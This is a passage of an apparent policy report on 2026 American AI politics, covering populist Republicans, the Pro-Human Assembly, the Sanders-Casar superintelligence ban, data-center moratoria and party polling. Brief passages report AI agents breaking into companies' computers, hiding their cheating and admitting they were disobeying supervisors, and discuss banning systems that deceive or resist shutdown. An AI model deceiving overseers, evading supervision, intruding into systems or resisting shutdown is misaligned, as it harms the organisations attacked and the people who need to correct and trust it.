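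Bannon's case against the technology executives around Trump is mostly about power. He calls them oligarchs and says they have money but not the public's trust. When Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown in September, he suspected their motives and argued that new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift their financial risk onto the public. David Sacks, who defends the industry, has a similar suspicion about licensing. Still, Bannon said that Anthropic "had it right" when it fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

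Bannon's distrust of AI companies does not by itself justify halting AI development. Many of the people who describe loss of control most vividly work for the companies he trusts least, so he has less reason to stop development if he discounts their warnings as a sales pitch. Believing them would give him a better reason than he gives now, because a machine nobody can control is dangerous even if its owner is honest.

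### Churches, family groups and the Pro-Human Assembly

Religious and family-policy groups have provided much of the right's organised opposition to AI companies. In early January 2026, about 90 people, including church leaders, conservative academics and labor union representatives, met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else would be there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes it as 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and protecting the human experience.

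"Pro-human" is a useful label for a coalition like this because a bishop can read it as a claim about the soul and a union official as a claim about jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Bannon, Beck, Kim and Moore, who had all signed the Statement on Superintelligence as well. It also lists Ryan T. Anderson, who heads the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children, signed as an organisation, as did the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

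The declaration covers more than child safety. Its principles, as the Future of Life Institute tested them in a poll, include a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a rule that developers must not design AI systems to copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. By signing, religious conservatives have endorsed demands about how companies build frontier AI.

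It is less clear which of the principles they would fight for. The Institute for Family Studies, for example, has done its own work on AI policy. Toscano, who signed the declaration, and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the institute, mostly to find out what voters in Republican states want. The policies they tested included making AI companies liable for harm to children, leaving states free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, and speeding up permits for power plants. They also tested liability for an AI that shuts down a power plant or helps a terrorist. They did not report a question about pausing or banning frontier development. The institute has also warned repeatedly against preemption, which has threatened the state laws that family groups care about.

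On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered the coalition in a Washington ballroom for an all-day meeting called the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). They included religious leaders from several denominations and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Bannon spoke directly after Sanders.

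Sanders and Bannon both criticized the power of the very rich. Sanders said that a handful of them were making the decisions about AI. Bannon opened with "American citizens are not going to be supplicants to the oligarchs", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, and said that he and Sanders were trying to rise above partisanship.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about the remedy. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" and said America should "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. The New Republic's reporter noticed an awkward silence in the room as he said this. Their disagreement over China matters for a halt to advanced AI because a treaty needs contact between the two countries,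 which Bannon wants to end.

NPR and The New Republic name no Republican officeholder among the speakers, although Democratic members of the House spoke. Bannon was the most prominent person there from the right, and he has no vote in Congress.

### How many votes the populists have

Hawley is the only Republican senator who has called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a national data-center moratorium. In November 2025, the American Institute of Physics' list of science bills showed one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican cosponsors for his testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

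Newsweek found two possible Republican allies on the moratorium, both senators. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire" about data centers. Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centers need. The bill stalled in the Senate, even though it falls far short of a national ban and Trump said he would have signed it.

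Newsweek also scores members of Congress on AI from 1 to 5, with low scores for sceptics. Hawley has a 2, Marshall a 2.3 and Husted a 3.2. Blumenthal, Hawley's Democratic partner, is just under 2, so Hawley's score is closer to his than to Husted's. The score averages over subjects such as jobs and energy, so it doesn't show who would vote for a halt.

Other Republicans have worked on AI without clearly belonging to the populist camp. Nathaniel Moran of Texas has a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu that would require a kill switch a person can operate. Russell Fry of South Carolina was founding a caucus for small AI businesses. Jay Obernolte has a bill with Lori Trahan, though Toscano and Stone say he is known to work closely with the industry. Marsha Blackburn, who helped sink the ban on state AI laws, has since written a long federal proposal.

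The populists' victories so far have been defensive, mainly the defeat of two attempts in 2025 to override state AI laws. Stopping a clause that technology companies want is an achievement for a small faction. But the populists have not yet got an AI bill of their own through Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In February 2026, *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) found congressional Republicans far from settling on a strategy even for electricity prices, the easiest part of the subject.

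Elections have not yet helped the populist right much. Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed a data-center moratorium, lost his Senate race in Michigan. One defeat in a bad year for the party doesn't show that his position lost him votes, but it leaves Hawley without a possible ally.

### Where the case runs into conservative beliefs

Conservatives have spent decades arguing that federal agencies are too powerful and too friendly to the left, and it is hard to imagine a halt to AI development without a strong federal agency that could inspect data centers and order companies to stop. Whatever powers a Republican Congress created would also pass to the next Democratic president. James Poulos, an editor at the media company Beck founded, argued in The Blaze (2026) that the left wants to control technology rather than stop it, and that the right is even more desperate for control. If he is right,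 neither side will want to stop AI while it might still gain control of it.

Populists can partly avoid the need for a new agency. Hawley's bill would give oversight of advanced AI systems to an existing department, require annual reports to Congress, and require congressional approval for any change to the definition of an advanced system. People who dislike agencies can also rely on lawsuits and state laws, which is one reason liability is so popular on the right. These can work for protecting children from chatbots, but they could not enforce a halt, because a court that hears a case two years later cannot monitor what a company is training now. Bannon seems to accept this when he mentions the Atomic Energy Commission, though most of his allies probably would not go that far.

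China is a harder problem for this case. Few people dislike the Chinese government more than the populist right does, so Trump's warning about losing the AI race to it ought to appeal to them. Bannon uses this hostility to argue for caution. He says America would no longer have to hurry if it first cut China off, which he thinks is possible "because we give them everything".

The plan depends on China being unable to go on without American chips and know-how, which Bannon asserts without evidence. Expelling Chinese researchers might make things worse. Of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR. Expelling them would weaken American laboratories and give their skills to the country Bannon wants to stop. Trump has also moved in the opposite direction,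 inviting Xi to Washington and agreeing to a dialogue on AI.

If the quarantine failed, Bannon would have to choose between slowing down anyway and racing. Nothing he has said suggests he would accept slowing down while China caught up. His support for a slowdown therefore seems to depend on a successful quarantine, which may never happen.

Populists built much of their influence by supporting Trump, and they still avoid opposing him more than they must. Hawley presented his first electricity bill as a way of keeping the president's promise. Blackburn named her AI proposal so that its initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. Bannon told NPR that AI was "one we're going to have to disagree on", but in the spring he was still arguing that Trump should seek a third term, which the Constitution forbids.

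Populist Republicans can argue that their disagreement with Trump on AI is real. Axios published the Hawley-Blumenthal letter the day after Trump called AI fears a hoax, and Hawley did not drop the demand for a vote. He can also hold out more easily than most Republicans because he won re-election in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030, after Trump is due to leave office. House members have a primary every two years and so have less freedom, which may be why so few people have joined him.

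Even if Trump were not an obstacle, most of this camp might not ask for a halt. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, seemed a natural supporter of one, since he had signed the Pro-Human Declaration and already called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that when Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar published their bill to ban superintelligence, Steinhauser said they deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, which may have put him off as much as the ban did.

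A populist could say that testing has to come first, because Congress is unlikely to ban a technology on the word of executives whom nobody trusts, and Hawley's program would give Congress its own evidence. That order is reasonable if there is time. The bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to start testing and almost a year to write its first plan. Congress would then have to agree on a law, but Amodei's warning about swarms of agents was for the next 6 to 12 months.

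## Progressive and labor Democrats and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The most direct attempt in Congress to halt frontier AI comes from the left of the Democratic Party. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. House sponsors include Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, Ro Khanna of California and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York.

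Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. They also want to pause work on the most powerful models short of superintelligence until a new federal department has written safety rules for them.

### What the bill would ban

Under the proposed ban, a system counts as superintelligence if it either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release. A system that was bad at most things but could plan and carry out a lethal pandemic would meet the second test.

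The sponsors narrowed the definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have outlawed roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build. The version in Congress would allow a system as good as a typical person and ban only those that go further. The press release doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or a leading expert, which are very different thresholds.

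The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: systems that deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

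The part of the ban that covers deception could take effect well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. A strict regulator might call that deception and outlaw models that already exist, while a lenient one might act only on much worse behavior. The strength of the ban would depend a lot on who ran the new department.

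### How the pause would work

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to The Standard (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, so this bill would cover more models. The new department's secretary would adjust this bill's threshold every year.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that had not yet been released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change how it behaves. Companies could presumably keep selling models already on the market, but they apparently couldn't fine-tune them, and it is not obvious how a company would then repair a dangerous fault found after release.

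The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had put the required safety rules in place. The best-known earlier call for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, asked for at least six months. Tying the end of the pause to rules makes more sense if the point is safety, because six months of waiting achieves nothing by itself. It also gives a lot of power to whoever staffs the department. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few offices empty.

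Afterwards, developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing it. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. Under Hawley's bill, by comparison, the energy secretary would report on whether to have licences.

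People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from working in the industry for 10 years. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Harsh penalties have a practical purpose because the industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and a large company might treat an ordinary fine as a cost of doing business.

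### The case for a ban and the main objections

Sanders's argument is mostly about control. He told reporters that it would be "irresponsible" to let companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit they are losing control, according to Roll Call. His office pointed out that major AI companies had said they would stop or pause if their safeguards failed to keep up with their technology, and accused them of taking no meaningful steps to follow through.

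Some of the companies' employees agree with Sanders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. These two employees may not represent their colleagues, but they have seen more of the technology than most of the politicians debating it, and they gain nothing obvious by asking Congress to ban their employers' biggest project.

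The most common objection concerns China, as it does among Republicans. Some people, including some in the tech industry, told Casar they opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar answered in a September 15 speech to the Pro-Human Assembly that "no one can win the AI arms race" and that putting up guardrails first is the best way to show that America is serious about a deal. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) also quotes Sanders comparing a treaty with Xi to Ronald Reagan's with Mikhail Gorbachev.

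Sanders's comparison to Reagan shows that bitter rivals can sign a deal when both are frightened. But Reagan built up American forces before he negotiated, and he did not stop first in the hope that Moscow would follow. Missiles are also easier for inspectors to count than training runs. Casar could reply that the bill does not rely on goodwill alone, because it directs the government to use export controls as well as diplomacy to prevent superintelligence abroad. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, made a more modest request to Trump and Xi for "basic inspections and safety standards".

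Another objection is that a pause would harm people who need the medical advances AI could bring. The day after the midterms, Ansari wrote on X that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". Someone who said they had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save their life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Casar has also said he is excited about "medical breakthroughs". Scientists could keep using existing models during a pause, so the loss would be whatever the next generation would have found in that time, and nobody knows how large that is. Supporters of the bill have to argue that the danger of superintelligence is worse than this loss, and neither side can be proven right until somebody builds it.

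### The data-center moratorium

Sanders had already tried to slow AI by restricting data centers. On March 25, 2026, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need.

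The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it:

- The government would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity".
- There would have to be policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies. Local communities could reject them, and they would have to create union jobs.

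*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That is only partly accurate, because companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have. But they couldn't install newer equipment there, so the limit would tighten over time and be harder to avoid than a moratorium on new buildings alone.

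Sanders's September pause would end when the safety rules were ready. His March moratorium would continue, even if every model were safe, until Congress had also settled who gets the money, what happens to displaced workers and how data centers affect the climate. Hawley's moratorium has far fewer conditions and would end with guarantees on electricity prices.

Section 4 would probably annoy allied governments more than any American company. It tells the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centers or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country requires both that AI companies share their wealth and that data centers create union jobs, so the rule, read literally, would cut off Britain and Japan along with China. This restriction partly answers the worry that other countries would get ahead in AI while America paused,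 at least for countries that depend on American hardware.

The bill would also let the energy secretary inspect data centers, issue subpoenas and publish quarterly figures on the centers' energy use. Those powers are meant to enforce the moratorium, but a government would need the same information to halt frontier training.

The findings at the start of the moratorium bill suggest that Sanders was mainly worried about jobs in the spring. Of the ten experts and business leaders whose warnings they list, six warn about AI replacing workers, including the head of Ford, who predicts that it will eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in America. Only the warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", is plainly about extinction. The bill also cites the Statement on Superintelligence, so Sanders already knew about the fear of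 extinction. By September he was emphasizing it most, and he was citing cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organizations' computers.

### From inequality to a halt

Democrats should be "AI populists", Casar said in an interview quoted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). He wants them to stand with working people who sense that AI will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" while leaving millions of Americans poorer and less free. Sanders similarly argues that a handful of very rich men own the technology, and that it will make them richer and more powerful while workers lose jobs and face higher electricity bills. He says the owners won't give any of this up voluntarily, so the public has to take control through the government.

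"Control" could mean several things, and most of them don't require anyone to stop training models. If too few people get the profits, the obvious remedy is taxation or public ownership. Sanders has proposed a bill for 50% public ownership of American AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American, according to Tom's Hardware. If employers use AI to cut jobs or spy on staff, labor law can deal with that. A pause wouldn't protect workers very well, since employers could go on replacing people with the models already on sale.

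Public ownership of AI companies might make a ban on superintelligence harder to win, because people who receive a check from an industry have a reason to want it to grow. Paying $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million Americans would take about $340 billion, and much of that would presumably have to come from the AI companies' growth. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and few politicians there run on ending drilling. Sanders can consistently support both policies by sharing the profits of ordinary AI while banning superintelligence, but voters who like his dividend bill won't necessarily support the ban.

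The progressive argument can lead to a halt in two ways. Sanders adds the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, so it makes no difference whether he or Elon Musk owns half of it. The second way is to argue that even a superintelligence that obeyed orders perfectly would give its owners more power than any government could easily check, which is the progressives' original complaint in its most extreme form. Casar hints at this when he warns about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

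The alternative of having the government own an obedient superintelligence may not reassure progressives who think the Trump administration would probably be its first owner.

Ocasio-Cortez focuses more on billionaires. She told her email list that they want people to believe robots will destroy humanity, but "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves". She said that people must take safety concerns seriously, and asked for strict safety standards, public oversight and the use of existing laws against companies that cause harm, none of which would halt training. She also sponsors the superintelligence ban, so she clearly sees the two fears as compatible. But if the oligarchs are the main danger, a law that broke their power and let training continue might satisfy her, though it shouldn't satisfy Sanders.

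Some left-wing critics of the industry go further and regard the extinction warnings as marketing. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise miracles from AI and people who predict doom both exaggerate what it can do, and distract from harms that are already happening, such as bad working conditions and unreliable automated decisions. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would target something imaginary, and campaigning for it would help the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are.

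Bender and Hanna's side had an easier case to make before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' computers. They could still say that the break-ins show reckless companies with poor security, which is a good reason for liability laws but little evidence about superintelligence. Their claim that insiders spread fear to sell products is also hard to apply to engineers such as Scholz, who want the law to forbid the product.

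### What unions have asked for

Union leaders have associated with advocates of a halt without clearly joining them. The scheduled speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly included Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, and Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), as well as a Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn. The AFT and the AFL-CIO's technology institute had already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence.

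Labor groups' signatures on the declaration are the best evidence that organized labor might support a halt, but they are fairly weak evidence, because a union could sign mainly for the declaration's principles about work and children. One signatory was an institute attached to the AFL-CIO, not the federation itself. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the Los Angeles Times described support from AI employees and experts, but not from unions.

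In contract negotiations, unions mostly fight for control over how employers use AI. After a strike that lasted almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write scripts in place of its members but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have pressed states to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. These demands would protect particular workers whether or not AI models improved.

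The AFT has also taken $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy, announced in 2025, to train teachers in using AI. A union that runs a training program on the companies' products would be an unusual leader for a campaign to stop them, though Weingarten can reasonably say that teachers need to understand tools their pupils already use.

Construction workers have a more direct interest in the outcome because they build the data centers. Sanders seems to have anticipated this. His moratorium bill requires data centers built after the moratorium to pay prevailing wages, use registered apprenticeships and sign project labor agreements, which set terms with unions before work begins. An electrician might still prefer a job this year to a better one that has to wait for Congress to pass major economic legislation.

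### What other Democrats proposed after Jacob Coxon resigned

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had joined only in May, after years at OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, most of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation.

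Several were possible candidates for president in 2028, but what they proposed was much milder than Sanders's bill.

Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut sounded the most alarmed, describing companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first". He then said that a regulatory system could easily solve this while letting the research continue. That rules out a halt, which is odd because most people who thought a company was building a death machine would want it to stop.

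Khanna asked for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, hearings with researchers like Coxon, and whistleblower protections. Pete Buttigieg, Biden's transportation secretary, made a similar comparison on television that Sunday. He said AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity and wanted a kill switch for rogue AI.

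Regulating AI like nuclear power would lead to different laws than regulating it like aviation. A company needs a licence before it builds a nuclear reactor, so a nuclear-style agency could refuse to let a company start training a model. An aircraft maker builds a prototype first, and the authorities certify the design before it carries passengers, so an aviation-style agency would mostly decide what happens to a finished model. Khanna's criminal penalties apply to release, so they follow the aviation approach. Two weeks later he also backed the nuclear approach by sponsoring the Sanders–Casar bill.

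The day after Coxon resigned, Newsom announced that he had signed two state AI safety bills, and on September 18 he issued an executive order to speed them up. He also told officials to explore whether California should require a kill switch for the most advanced models. He urged Trump and Congress to adopt California's rules, or at least to treat them as a minimum.

This was a change for Newsom. In September 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. He argued that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The events of the two years since may have changed his mind. But many of the companies are in his state, and judging by his record, he seems to move towards regulation when the public does.

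Illinois governor JB Pritzker called for "immediate action from the industry and Washington" and said that people need to listen when AI researchers blow the whistle. Mark Kelly of Arizona published a plan whose boldest idea was a trust fund to pay for infrastructure and retrain workers whose jobs AI threatens. Maryland governor Wes Moore organized his plan around safety, workers and children.

Kelly's fund is perhaps the clearest case of a Democrat responding to fears about superintelligence with a jobs policy. A retraining program helps people who have lost work to machines, but it does nothing about Coxon's warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

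Khanna is the only one of these politicians who backs a ban on superintelligence. Some Democrats who take the danger just as seriously prefer to study it. Representative Brad Sherman of California compares the arrival of smarter machines to that of modern humans among the Neanderthals, for whom it "didn't work out well". In his *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he proposes research into how to detect and prevent ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems, at a cost of "a few million" dollars. This research would help a regulator decide when to order a stop, but Sherman's proposal doesn't create a regulator.

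### Democrats closer to the industry

Other Democrats want to regulate frontier AI in a way the industry can accept. One is Lori Trahan, who drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The draft would impose some safety duties in exchange for a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development.

Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, went further and supported the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, even though it threatened his own state's law. He worried that companies would face different rules in every state. Like Trahan, he shows that some Democrats are also friendly to AI companies.

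A Democrat can defend this approach in good faith. Fifty sets of rules are hard for a small company to follow, Democrats need Republican votes to pass anything, and a modest federal law may protect people better than a proposed ban that never passes. Progressives would answer that a weak federal law could be worse than none if it also stops California and New York from writing stronger ones. Neither side of this argument is asking for a halt.

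### Do Democrats agree on anything?

After the midterms, the journalist Rogé Karma argued in The Atlantic that Democrats had won the politics of AI but had no plan to regulate it. He wrote that Trump had left them "the exclusive political use of the AI backlash", but that they "don't even agree on what problems need to be solved in the first place".

Karma starts with data centers, which ought to be an easy issue for Democrats to agree on because so many voters dislike them. Some Democratic candidates wanted data centers to pay for their own power, some wanted to require local approval, and others wanted to end their tax breaks. A few, including Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, campaigned on a full moratorium but differed on how long it would last and what would end it. Democrats agree even less on other AI issues. Some worry about mass unemployment, some about deepfakes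 (realistic faked video or audio) or children attached to chatbots, and some about rogue agents or extinction. Even those who worry about safety have ideas that are "all over the place".

Hot Air's own conclusion is harsher. Its writer thinks Democrats helped "whip up hysteria" on a subject they don't fully understand, cost investors a great deal of money, and will now disappoint the voters they frightened. He also expects the industry to find ways around any rules, for instance by putting data centers in old mines, at sea or in people's homes. That might get around local objections to noise and ugly buildings, but not the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is based on the number of operations used to train a model, wherever the computers are.

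Karma is right that the Democratic Party as a whole has no plan, but its left wing does. Sanders and Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence that includes a definition, a threshold, a department and penalties, though many Democrats dislike it.

People who fear unemployment from AI and people who fear extinction may both want a federal agency with the power to refuse approval. Democrats are closer on this point than Karma suggests. Khanna and Buttigieg want an agency modeled on existing regulators. In June 2026 Luz Rivas, a California Democrat and a less prominent voice on AI, introduced a bill for a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence (WTFVote, *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bill went to the same House committee as Casar's.

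Sanders, Khanna and Murphy still disagree about what such an agency should be allowed to stop. Sanders would forbid large training runs until the agency is ready, Khanna's plan would punish the release of uncertified models, and Murphy wants research to continue. If Democrats worried about AI agreed on an agency, it would probably start with control over releases, which nearly all of them accept. Sanders and Casar would then have to persuade their colleagues to give it power over training. Sanders doesn't want to leave that argument to the next Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported in September.

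## What each party's voters think, and how they voted in 2026

Candidates who took Sanders's advice in the autumn of 2026 were speaking to a public that was largely worried about AI. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 73% said AI companies were not doing enough about its dangers. Like the answers to the 2024 poll on regulation, these are consistent with support for any of the four demands, from child safety to a halt.

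Voters' opinion of AI also shifted within weeks. Navigator Research, a polling project run by Democratic-aligned firms, found in December 2025 that 49% of registered voters had a favorable view of AI. By September 2026, 42% had a favorable view and 51% an unfavorable one. In the first days of October, 46% were favorable and 45% unfavorable, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so some of the alarm that month was probably a reaction to the news.

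### What voters in each party fear

An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos broke down people's fears about AI by party. The figures below, from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, are the percentages of each group who agreed.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63 | 58 | 47 |
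| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Democrats are more worried on every item. The gap is widest on inequality, as one would expect from the parties' general views on the economy. The parties are closer on more concrete dangers. Among all Americans, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and most Republicans agreed on both.

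Fear of extinction is the most direct reason to support a halt, and only 33% of Americans rated extinction a high risk. The share who might accept a halt because of it is probably larger. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk starts at 10%, and someone who agreed with him might not call that "high" but still think it far too dangerous to accept. To win over such people, campaigners would have to persuade them that a fairly unlikely disaster justifies a drastic law, which is harder than frightening them.

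Many people who distrust AI also find it useful. In the same poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Among Republicans, 57% said it was good for them, and 55% of Democrats said it was bad.

### Rules for AI companies

Democratic and Republican voters hardly differ on AI regulation. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) found in *Views of AI and data centers* that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society, including 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Support was lowest among independents, at 52%. Most people who liked AI also wanted more regulation. Navigator carried out the survey online in December 2025 with 1,000 voters.

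Toscano and Stone asked about something closer to frontier AI. In their January 2026 survey, 69% of voters thought a company should face major fines if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% thought so if its AI gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was generally a little higher in the five Republican-leaning states they studied than in the country as a whole. Their institute campaigns against federal preemption, but they tried to word the questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of AI.

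These are penalties for harm that has already happened. Voters who want to fine a company after a blackout don't necessarily want officials to inspect its models beforehand, let alone stop it from training the next one. The same respondents were open to some of the industry's arguments. Toscano and Stone showed them a statement by David Sacks, without naming him, that the country must do everything it can to help its AI companies win, including removing red tape. More agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%).

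Democrats are slightly more likely than Republicans to want rules on AI, but much less likely to trust the government to regulate it well. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans, but only 36% of Democrats, had at least some trust in the United States to do so. The trust gap probably exists because Trump would be in charge of the rules, and it might well reverse under a Democratic president.

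### Data centers

Opinion on data centers changed faster. In Navigator's December 2025 survey, 36% of voters said they would support a data center in their community, 32% would oppose one, and 32% were unsure. By late summer, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed one, 11% were in favor, and about a quarter took neither side. In the exit poll that November, 76% of voters said they would oppose one.

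Differences between pollsters account for some of the apparent rise in opposition to data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) put opposition at 49% in February and March, while a March Gallup poll put it at 70%. But Navigator also found a jump when it repeated its own question. By September, most Americans wanted construction slowed or halted, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026).

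Opposition to data centers has grown in both parties, and more among Democrats. In Annenberg's early figures, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed them. In an August survey, 76% and 52% did, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). This is apparently the UMass poll, since the numbers match. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, also report that views became more negative and more partisan within six months.

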